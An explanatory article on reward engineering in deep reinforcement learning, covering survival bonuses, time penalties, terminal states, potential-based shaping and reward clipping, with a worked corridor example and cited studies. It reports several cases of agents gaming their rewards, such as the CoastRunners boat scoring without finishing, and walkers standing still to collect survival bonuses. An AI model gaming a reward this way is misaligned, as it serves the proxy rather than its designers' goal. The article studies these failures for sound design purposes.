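# Reward engineering in deep reinforcement learning for games: survival bonuses, life-loss penalties, progress rewards and reward clipping

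## What is reward engineering, and why do game-playing agents need it?

Reward engineering is the design of the numerical signal from which a reinforcement learning program learns its behaviour. The program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment, receives a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. Video games suit this method because they already keep score, but people who train game-playing agents often alter the score before the agent learns from it. They may add a small reward for every moment the player stays alive, treat a lost life as the end of the game, reward progress towards a goal, or cut large rewards to a standard size. These changes can make learning faster or steadier, but they can also alter what the agent learns to do.

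### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes a state (in a video game, usually the last few images on the screen), takes an action such as a joystick movement, and receives a reward, a single number that may be zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes that rule. The approach assumes that a designer can express any goal as maximising an expected sum of rewards, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites as the "reward hypothesis".

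A small invented game, the corridor game, illustrates these definitions. The player starts at cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. On each step, the player moves one cell left, moves one cell right or waits. Reaching the flag at cell 10 gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Stepping left from cell 0 into a pit also ends the game, but gives zero reward. Every other step gives zero reward, and there is no time limit.

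Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counted for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The return is the sum of discounted rewards up to the end of the game. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. In the corridor game, γ is 0.99. A player who walks straight to the flag takes ten steps and receives nothing for the first nine and 10 for the last, so the return from the start is 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.14. Waiting for one step along the way lowers it to 9.04. The return is 0 if the player falls into the pit or waits forever.

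The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004 per cent of its size when γ is 0.99 and about 90 per cent when γ is 0.9999. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) let their agent, Agent57, choose among discount factors across this range, because some games require it to account for distant rewards, while others become slow and unstable to learn when it does.

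The value of a state, or of an action taken in that state, is the return the agent expects from there. Researchers write the best achievable value of action *a* in state *s* as Q\*(s, a), and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in it. At the start of the corridor, moving right has a value of 9.14, waiting 9.04 and moving left 0. An agent with these values can pick the best action without further planning. But the gap between moving right and waiting is only 0.09, so a small error in the estimates can reverse the choice. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) describes the same problem in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. Almost any bounce soon breaks a brick, so the values of aiming left and aiming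 right are nearly equal, although good aim brings much more reward later.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. In Q-learning, each step moves the estimate for the last action towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Suppose that all estimates in the corridor start at zero, that the agent replaces each estimate with its target, and that it happens to walk straight to the flag every time. The first walk changes only the value of moving right from cell 9, which becomes 10. On the second walk, the value of moving right from cell 8 becomes 9.9. Each later walk changes the estimate one cell further back, reaching the start on the tenth walk.

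The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, since a video game has too many screens to list. Mnih and colleagues fed their network the last four frames in grey, at 84 by 84 pixels, and it produced one value for each action. The agent took the action with the highest value most of the time and a random action otherwise. It stored up to a million recent frames of experience and learned from small random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. The best-known version, from 2015, also computes its targets with an older copy of the network. Roderick and colleagues explain that this gives the network a stable target to fit. The 2013 agent used the same design and learning parameters for seven Atari 2600 games. It beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

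### Why a terminal state counts as zero

An episode is one run of training experience, from a start state to an end state or a time limit. A terminal state is one after which the algorithm counts all future reward as zero. In DQN, the target is the reward r alone if the next state s′ is terminal, and r + γ max Q(s′, a′) otherwise.

When a game is truly over, the value of the final state is zero, because no action or reward can follow. This gives learning a known value to start from. Every other target depends on an estimate, which depends on another estimate, until the chain reaches the final state, whose value needs no estimating. In the corridor, the correct values spread backwards from the flag in this way.

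If a programmer marks a state as terminal, the algorithm cannot check whether the game really ends there. The agent learns to expect nothing after it, even when the game would have continued and brought much more reward. Because a terminal state is worth zero, the agent learns to avoid it when the remaining rewards are positive and to reach it as soon as it can when they are negative.

Programmers get this wrong by accident, most often with time limits. Gymnasium, maintained by the Farama Foundation, is a widely used software interface between agents and environments. Its *Handling Time Limits* page uses "termination" only for endings that belong to the task, such as success, failure or a robot falling over, and "truncation" for runs cut off for convenience. The state in which a run is truncated keeps its value. Suppose someone adds a 100-step cut-off to the corridor game for training only,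 and it falls just as the player steps from cell 8 to cell 9. The right target is the discounted value of cell 9, 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. A program that confuses the two kinds of ending records 0, so the agent learns that a step towards the flag was worthless.

The mistake was common enough that the maintainers changed the interface to force programmers to distinguish the two. In July 2022, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four DQN tutorials in a Google search handled the distinction correctly. When the time limit is part of the task, however, reaching it is a genuine ending. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the agent's input should then include the time remaining, since the same position is worth less with two steps left than with fifty.

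### Objective, training reward and evaluation score

Most of the trouble with reward engineering is easier to understand if we distinguish between the true objective (what the designer wants done), the reward used in training, and the score used afterwards to judge the result. The reward is easily confused with the true objective.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the separation between reward and evaluation score, for robots rather than games. The designer starts from an instruction I. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy, which a score function S rates against the instruction. Reward design is the search for the R that maximizes S(L(E, R), I). R does not have to resemble S, and a reward that copies the evaluation score exactly may produce a worse policy than one that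 differs from it, if the agent cannot learn from the copy.

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on clipped rewards but evaluated it on the unmodified games. To evaluate an agent across many games, researchers usually convert its scores to a human-normalised scale, where random play is 0 per cent and a human baseline is 100. In the 2013 results, DQN scored roughly 560 per cent in Breakout and 6 per cent in Seaquest, a submarine game.

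Even the evaluation score can be a poor measure of the objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without finishing the race.

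Someone therefore has to choose the objective, since the game itself doesn't determine it. For its Atari experiments, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) used measures of game completion as the true objective. Five experts had proposed definitions separately, then rated them over three rounds until they agreed. Completion is a defensible choice for a game that has an end to reach, but for Breakout, which most people play for points, the score seems at least as good an objective.

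### Why the raw score is hard to learn from

When the score is the objective, or close to it, training an agent directly on the score works in many games. Most Atari games give rewards often, and *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) attributes the good results of most algorithms on them to this frequency. Training is harder when rewards are rare or late, or when one algorithm is used for games with very different reward scales.

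Rare rewards are a problem because an agent cannot learn from a reward it has never received. A player who acts at random in the corridor game reaches the flag before the pit in one game out of eleven, which is often enough to learn from. If the flag is moved to cell 100, the odds fall to one in 101. Rewards are far harder to reach by chance in games that require an exact sequence of moves. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how the player in Montezuma's Revenge must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder before collecting a key, which gives the first reward in the game. DQN, which explores by occasionally acting at random, still scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) counts only two rewards in the first room, 100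 for the key and 300 for leaving.

Delayed rewards cause a different difficulty, because the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions earned the reward. Bowling is a mild case. *FRESH* (2020) points out that a player who knocks down all the pins in one turn gets no points for it until the end of the next, so the points follow the wrong throw. The problem is more severe in Skiing, where the player must pass through a series of gates as fast as possible and gets a five-second penalty for each one missed. Badia and colleagues describe the reward as arriving only at the end. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) gives a more detailed account, in which the agent receives a small negative reward for elapsed time at every step and a further penalty at the finish. In both accounts, the penalty for missing an early gate arrives much later. A low discount factor γ adds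 to the problem by giving distant penalties less weight than near ones, so the agent can improve its return by skiing slowly to delay the finish.

Scores also differ in size from game to game. Rewards in Pong range from -1 to 1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn a reward of 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). A neural network learns by correcting its errors, and larger errors produce larger corrections. Settings that produce sensible corrections in Pong may therefore produce far too large ones in Ms. Pac-Man.

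The raw score is still usable. Agent57, built by Badia and colleagues, was the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing. But it also relied on an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and on the adjustable discount factor.

### Four common devices

Designers more often use simpler tools. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward to make learning faster or easier. DeepMind (2020) describes it as giving the agent some rewards on the way to a solution instead of only for the final outcome. Some of the tools below are reward shaping, while others change when an episode ends or limit how large a reward can be.

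| Device | What it alters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus, or its opposite, a time penalty | Adds a constant to the reward at every step | To keep the agent alive, or to make it finish quickly |
| Life-loss termination, often discussed with the death penalty | Moves the point where an episode ends; a death penalty adds a negative reward there | To teach the agent early that losing a life is bad |
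| Progress reward | Adds a dense term, paid for nearing a goal or passing markers | To guide the agent when the real reward is rare or late |
| Reward clipping | Limits the size of each reward, usually to between −1 and +1 | To let one set of learning parameters serve many games |

Choosing among these and setting their sizes is largely trial and error, a process Lee and colleagues call slow and brittle. For example, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tried to get an agent playing Skiing to pass between the two flags that mark each gate by adding a reward based on its horizontal distance to them. The agent learned to ski to a point between the flags and stop there, so the paper added another reward proportional to the agent's speed.

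## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A designer who changes a reward can often work out in advance whether the optimal policy, the one with the highest return, will stay the same (several policies may tie). Simple arithmetic is enough when the change multiplies all rewards by a number, adds a constant to them, or compresses the large ones. The effect of adding rewards that guide the agent is harder to judge, but a theorem from 1999 addresses that case.

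### Multiplying, adding and compressing

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the flag in the corridor game gave a reward of 100 instead of 10, walking straight to it would still be better than waiting one step on the way, with a return of 91.4 compared to 90.4. But the multiplier must apply to all the rewards. Doubling the reward for coins but not the reward for finishing makes finishing less valuable relative to collecting coins, which may change the best policy.

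Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. If episodes last equally long under every policy, every return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a version of the corridor game that always lasted 100 steps, adding 1 per step would raise every return by 63.4.

The actual corridor game ends when the player reaches the flag or the pit, so T depends on what the player does. With 1 added per step, walking straight to the flag is worth 9.14 + 9.56 = 18.7, but waiting forever is worth 100, so the best player waits forever. With 2 subtracted per step, walking to the flag is worth about −10 and jumping into the pit is worth −2, so the best player jumps.

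*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, isolates this effect in a game with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Changing every reward from +1 to −1 reverses the best choice, although the two reward functions differ only by a constant. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents trained to copy demonstrations in small grid worlds ran every episode to the time limit and failed the task when rewards were always positive. Always-negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end the episode, but less well when there were other ways to end it. The next section covers how large a bonus or penalty must be to change behaviour.

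Compressing large rewards, for example by taking square roots, can change which behaviour is best. The square root preserves which of two single rewards is larger, but the agent maximises a sum. Suppose a player can have either one prize of 10 or five coins of 1, all at about the same time. The prize is worth twice as much as the coins, but after taking square roots it is worth about 3.2 and the coins are still worth 5 in total. The best choice can also change when rewards depend on chance. A one-in-ten chance of 100 is worth 10 on average, which is more than a certain 5, but after taking square roots the gamble is worth 1 on average and the certain reward is worth about 2.2.

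*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes how such classes of change relate. Changes that keep rewards in order and keep zero at zero form a different class from changes that preserve the optimal policies, though multiplication by a positive number belongs to both. A change that belongs only to the first class can still preserve the optimal policies in a particular game. In the corridor game, the only non-zero reward is 10, so replacing it with any other positive number is the same as multiplying every reward by a positive number. Reward clipping, another non-linear change, is harmless in some games for the same reason.

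### Adding a potential

None of these changes gives the agent any guidance. For that, the designer has to reward some moves more than others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that there is a safe way to do so. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. It is usually a guess at how good the state is, such as its nearness to the goal. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives, on top of the game's own reward,

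F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever numbers the designer chose, the optimal policies with this addition are the same as those without it.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, a pattern that mathematicians call telescoping. After N steps only the two ends are left:

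γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the game never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. If the game does end, the first term is zero provided that terminal states have a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

The same holds for the value of each action, which becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides on the theorem that this is true of every policy, not just the best one. A policy that fell slightly short of optimal before the shaping therefore falls short by the same amount afterwards.

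In the corridor game, let Φ be the cell number, and let it be zero at the flag and the pit. A step right from cell k then earns 0.99(k + 1) − k, which is 0.99 from cell 0 and 0.91 from cell 8. Waiting in cell k earns −0.01k. The step from cell 9 to the flag earns 0 − 9 = −9.

| Policy | Shaping rewards in order | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the flag | 0.99, 0.98, … 0.91, then −9 | 8.22 − 8.22 = 0 |
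| Walk to cell 5 and wait there forever | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, then −0.05 at every step | 4.75 − 4.75 = 0 |
| Step right and left forever | 0.99, −1, 0.99, −1, … | 0 |
| Jump into the pit | 0 | 0 |

The start has a potential of 0, so the sum is zero for every policy. The −9 cancels what the player received on the way, so it isn't a punishment for winning. With the flag's own reward of 10, the last step is still worth 1, which is better than waiting in cell 9, now worth 0.90.

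### In what sense no other form will do

The 1999 paper also describes the potential form as necessary, meaning that it is the only form a designer can safely use without knowing how the game works. According to the paper's abstract, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Many other additions still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular game. In the corridor game, a penalty of 1 for falling into the pit isn't potential-based, but it doesn't change the best policy because the best player never goes near the pit. If the pit hid a small treasure, the same penalty could change the best policy.

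A designer who knows the game can safely change the reward in more ways. Skalse and colleagues give the complete set of safe changes for a known environment. However, checking whether a change is in that set requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who already knew that would have little need to train an agent.

Later work has looked for a compromise, mainly for the bonuses agents get for reaching unfamiliar situations. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several of these methods. One, generalized reward matching, takes back every bonus in full before the episode ends. Another, ADOPS (2025), uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better than a good one. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, while earlier potential-style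 corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. ADOPS's guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

The potential may also change during training. The cancellation still works if each step uses the potential as it stood when the agent left one state and as it stood when the agent arrived in the next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential that an image-reading AI model supplies. For agents such as DQN, which learn from stored experience, Bahrpeyma points out that recomputing only the arrival state's potential in an old shaping reward breaks the cancellation. Recomputing the potentials of both states is sound at any one moment, but the agent then faces a series of slightly different learning problems.

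Shaping rewards that an AI model writes freely as code are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim invariance for its generated rewards, and warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route is best.

### Terminal states need a potential of zero

The proof left a term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which this term isn't zero and changes the best behaviour. From one state, the agent can move to either of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

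The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the flag keeps a potential of 10, its cell number, and a neural network that supplies the other potentials wrongly gives the pit 20. Jumping into the pit is then worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, more than the 9.14 + 9.04 = 18.2 for walking to the flag. Setting both terminal potentials to zero removes the problem, however inaccurate the network's other outputs are. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final step instead. That fails, because the leftover then depends on the potential of the state just before the end.

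This condition also explains why a fixed bonus per step is risky. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For a bonus of 1 and a γ of 0.99, that potential is −100 in every state, including terminal states, where it should be zero. Correct shaping would give 100 on the last step, instead of the 1 that an ordinary survival bonus gives, to make up for the bonuses the player loses by finishing.

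Müller and Kudenko raise this objection to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), which treats a constant shift as leaving the optimal policy unchanged and uses it to control how much the agent explores. A constant shift can affect both exploration and the optimal policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent related to DQN adjusted the settings of a search program. Adding −1, −3 or −5 to the reward gave better results than adding +1, +3 or +5, and the positive constants failed completely on problems larger than size 50. The paper attributes the advantage to exploration. But if a run stops once the program has solved the problem, a positive constant would also reward the agent for delaying the solution.

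When a time limit cuts an episode off, the right potential for the last state depends on how the algorithm treats the cut-off. Grześ requires a potential of zero there, which is correct if the algorithm counts nothing after the cut-off. If the algorithm treats it as a truncation and adds the estimated value of continuing, the state should keep its ordinary potential, because that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover shaping term. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the cut-off in a grid world with a reward of −1 per step. Because their potentials were large and negative, being cut off brought a large positive reward, and some runs got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.

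*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues against keeping the guarantee throughout training, because shaping that leaves returns unchanged gives the agent no lasting incentive to explore when the only reward is at the goal. Its method lets the shaping bias the policy at first, then uses a further procedure to recover the optimal policy.

### Why the same optimum can be easier or harder to learn

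Even if a designer knows that the best policy is unchanged, they don't know how quickly an agent will find it or what the agent will do if training stops early. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

Wiewiora explained in 2003, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, what shaping does to a simple learner. Take two Q-learning agents that keep their estimates in a table. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. If they go through the same experience, every update changes both tables by the same amount. The shaped agent's error on a step is

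r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the other agent's error is identical, except that the two potentials enter through its estimates instead of its reward. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent that chooses by comparing actions, as DQN does, therefore behaves identically in both cases.

So shaping the corridor game with the cell number is like starting the agent with value estimates of 3 for cell 3 and 4 for cell 4. When the agent first tries each action in cell 3, the targets are 3.96 for moving right, 2.97 for waiting and 1.98 for moving left, so it ranks the actions correctly before it has seen the flag. The potential 10 − Φ, which is highest in the starting cell, leaves the same policy optimal. But its first targets in cell 3 are 5.94 for moving right and 7.92 for moving left, so the agent has to unlearn a preference for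 moving left.

Wiewiora's proof covers tables and closely related learning methods. In a neural network, changing one estimate changes others, so the equivalence need not hold exactly. Müller and Kudenko found in experiments that starting values still matter for both tabular and neural-network agents. In a 25-by-25 grid, they gave a tabular agent the true optimal values as its potential, which should be the best possible advice. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at zero, but failed to learn within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

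They then trained DQN on two standard control tasks, adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. In theory the constant should make no difference, but it did in both tasks. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, shaping helped if the constant lowered the reward per step or left it the same, and performance collapsed if the constant raised it. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step, it solved the task reliably only when the constant added 0 or 1 to each step. Adding 1, which exactly cancels that loss, worked best.

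Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this more systematically, with 160 training runs in two small grid games where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. They used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. In one game, a line of lava with a single gap lies between the player and the goal. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another on the shortest walkable path. With the larger of two fields of view, success averaged over training was 0.56 without shaping, 0.84 with the walking distance and 0.45 with the straight-line distance, though the difference between 0.56 and 0.45 was within the noise. None of the 20 agents given an ordinary bonus for each step nearer the goal, with no penalty for moving away, learned either game.

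The shaped agents also died more often at first. Over the first 500,000 steps, 23 per cent of episodes ended in the lava without shaping, 29 per cent with the walking-distance potential and 53 per cent with the straight-line potential. The potentials were negative and rose to zero at the goal. Lava also had to have a potential of zero because it ends the episode. Halfway along, a step into the lava therefore earned about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step forward earned about +0.12 under the straight-line potential. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training reacts to the immediate reward. Shaping also did harm in the game with a wall instead of lava. With the smaller field of view, three of ten agents with the walking-distance potential never learned, though every unshaped agent did. Shifting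 the potential did not fix this, and the cause is unknown.

### A test on a running robot

Most experiments on potential-based shaping use grids or simple control tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulated two-legged robot with ten leg joints, trained with PPO to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The baseline gave positive reward for following the commands and penalised effort, jerky movement and falls. A second version added direct rewards for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned, symmetrical legs. A third turned those three measures into potentials. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared them on the baseline reward alone.

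All three reached similar scores. The version with potentials learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but its main advantage was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.95, against 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 with the baseline. Robots trained on the baseline alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training, and both kinds of shaping corrected it. Direct rewards affected the final behaviour more than potentials did. Robots trained with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those trained with potentials averaged 0.639 metres.

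The researchers then varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Performance changed little when the rewards were added as potentials. When they were added directly at high weights, the robots earned the added reward at the expense of running. This effect was strongest with the reward for staying upright, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

These potentials were not exactly policy-preserving. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable when the shaping formula included the discount factor, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and kept a discount factor of 0.99 elsewhere. This equals correct shaping plus a direct reward of 0.01Φ(s′) at every step. Even at ten times the normal weight, the extra reward is only 0.1Φ(s′), whereas the ordinary direct rewards had normal weights between 1 and 5.

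## What does a fixed reward or cost for every time step teach an agent?

A survival bonus is a fixed positive reward for every step on which the agent has not died, fallen or failed, and a time penalty is a fixed negative reward for every step. Both are common in standard test tasks. In Gymnasium's walking tasks, which use the MuJoCo physics engine, the default bonus is 1 per step for the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant, and 5 for the Humanoid. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 per step until the car reaches the top of a hill.

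In most games, the player's actions affect when the episode ends, so a fixed reward or penalty for every time step gives the agent an incentive to prolong or shorten it. This incentive competes with the reward for doing the task.

### How large a bonus makes waiting worthwhile

Suppose that the corridor game pays a bonus b on every step, including the last. A player in cell 9 can step onto the flag, which gives R + b and ends the game, or wait, which gives b now and b on every later step. The later bonuses are worth γb/(1 − γ) in total, so waiting forever is better when

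b > R(1 − γ)/γ

With a flag worth 10 and a γ of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.101, so a per-step bonus of roughly one hundredth of the flag's reward is enough to stop an optimal agent from ever taking the flag.

The distance to the flag doesn't change the threshold, which is still 0.101 if the flag is 100 steps away. A player who walks from cell 0 and a player who waits there collect the same bonuses for the first ten steps. After that, the first player gets the flag's reward and the second gets the later bonuses, and discounting shrinks both by the same factor.

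The behaviour also changes abruptly. Waiting one step before finishing becomes better than finishing at once at exactly the same threshold. The best player goes straight to the flag until that threshold is passed, after which every further step of delay increases the return. If the game has a time limit that the player can see, the best player above the threshold stands beside the flag and steps onto it at the last moment. A designer who checks only whether the agent reaches the flag would not notice anything wrong.

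The threshold falls as γ rises, to about 0.01 at a γ of 0.999. A designer who raises γ to help the agent learn from distant rewards may therefore make a harmless bonus harmful.

### How large a penalty makes quitting worthwhile

Now suppose that the game subtracts c on every step instead. If the flag were the only way to end the game, no penalty would be too large, because the shortest route would also be the cheapest. But the corridor has a pit next to the start, and jumping into it costs c only once. Walking to a flag d steps away costs c a further d − 1 times before the game ends. Jumping is better when those further costs outweigh the prize:

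c(γ + γ² + … + γᵈ⁻¹) > γᵈ⁻¹R

When the flag is 10 steps away, the sum in brackets is 8.56 and the discounted prize is 9.14, so the threshold is about 1.07. When the flag is 100 steps away, the sum is 62.4 and the discounted prize is 3.70, so the threshold is about 0.059.

| Steps to the flag | Bonus above which waiting forever beats walking | Penalty above which jumping beats walking |
|---|---|---|
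| 10 | 0.101 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.059 |

A penalty of 0.1 is therefore safe in the two shorter corridors but makes the best player jump in the longest one. A designer who tunes a time penalty on a short level can't assume it will work on a longer one. The agent's skill matters too. A beginner who wanders may need 100 steps to reach a flag 10 steps away, so quitting can be the better choice for a beginner even when it would not be for an expert, and the agent may learn to quit before it learns to reach the flag.

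Where failure can't end the episode, a time penalty can make learning much easier. In Mountain Car, for example, the car is too weak to drive straight up the hill and must rock back and forth to build speed. If the only reward is at the top, an agent learns nothing until it gets there by chance. With a reward of −1 per step and value estimates that start at zero, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones.

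*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It mainly studies another way to help agents explore, which is to send them back to the start at random moments. On a longer version of the Mountain Car track, with a reward of −1 per step and 2,048 agents for each reset rate, the learning curves for different rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates did slight harm. The paper explains that the penalty gives the agent information on every step, so exploration no longer limits its learning.

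### Why walking robots learn to stand still

A walking task has no flag that ends the episode when the robot reaches it. A robot that walks without falling collects both the survival bonus and the reward for speed, so standing still is never the best policy for a perfect walker. But a robot that is still learning falls often, and each fall ends the episode, so the robot loses the bonuses it would have collected afterward.

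As a rough calculation, suppose that standing is perfectly safe and earns a robot a bonus of b per step, while walking earns 1 more per step for speed but carries a chance p of falling each time. Walking is worth more only if p is below (1 − γ)/(γb). With a γ of 0.99 and a bonus of 1, the robot should walk if it falls less than about once in 99 steps. With a bonus of 5, it should walk only if it falls less than once in 495 steps. With no bonus, it should walk however often it falls, since standing earns nothing.

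Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that a survival bonus can be too small or too large. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, using ten agents for each bonus and TD3, an algorithm for continuous movements. The rest of the reward increased with forward speed and decreased with effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. They tested all the agents without the bonus, so that none could score just by staying upright. The agents trained with a bonus of 1, the simulator's default, did far better than the others. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward, and a basic walk was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, it kept its balance but never took a step.

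The experiment shows that both errors occur in practice, and that the bonus has to be large enough to discourage falling but small enough to make walking worth the risk. It covers only one robot, one algorithm and three values, so it doesn't show how far the bonus can be from 1 and still work.

An agent is also more likely to settle for standing still when standing is easy. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues had the network choose target angles for the joints instead of the forces on them. A single fixed set of angles can hold the robot upright, so the agent quickly found that posture and collected the bonus by standing. The two-legged walker was especially prone to this. The researchers solved the problem without changing the reward, by starting episodes from more varied poses during the first 180,000 steps of training.

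Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, removed the survival bonus altogether when training very simple controllers for the MuJoCo robots. Their method makes small random changes to the controller, runs whole episodes, and moves towards the changes that earned more in total. On the four tasks with a survival bonus, it found controllers that stood still for 1,000 steps, the full length of an episode, so they subtracted the bonus during training. Standing still is especially well rewarded on the Humanoid task, where a robot that stands for the whole episode gets 5,000 from the bonus and they counted an average score of 6,000 as solving the task.

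Removing the bonus helped one group's robots to walk and stopped the other's from learning, probably because the groups used different algorithms. Random search compares the total rewards of whole episodes, so a controller that falls early scores lower than one that keeps moving, even without a bonus. TD3 learns from single steps and has to learn that a lunge forward leads to a fall. The robots and simulators also differed, so this explanation is only a guess. But a bonus that suits one algorithm may be wrong for another on a similar task.

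In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, luckeciano, an entrant in a walking contest for a simulated human body run on software called osim-rl, told the organisers that most of the positive reward came from staying alive and from the duration of footsteps. In one test the agent took a single long footstep and earned 47 points, losing only about 10 for effort and for ignoring the commanded speed. The entrant warned that top submissions might not walk at all. Contestants could not test without the bonus for staying alive, because the same formula decided the ranking.

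In some games, an agent that learns to stay alive also learns to score. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to get a high score in Breakout. A player can stay alive only by returning the ball, and returned balls eventually break bricks. They add that an agent given negative rewards will try to end the episode as quickly as it can.

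### Constants that nobody chose

A designer can add a survival bonus by accident, because a reward written as "1 minus the cost" includes a bonus of 1 for every step. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a simulated muscle-driven figure on a reward of this form, with muscle effort as the cost. When they removed the effort term and rewarded only survival, the figure survived no more often (68 per cent, against 69 per cent before), used more effort and exceeded its operating limits by more. The constant 1 had already raised survival about as far as this training method could.

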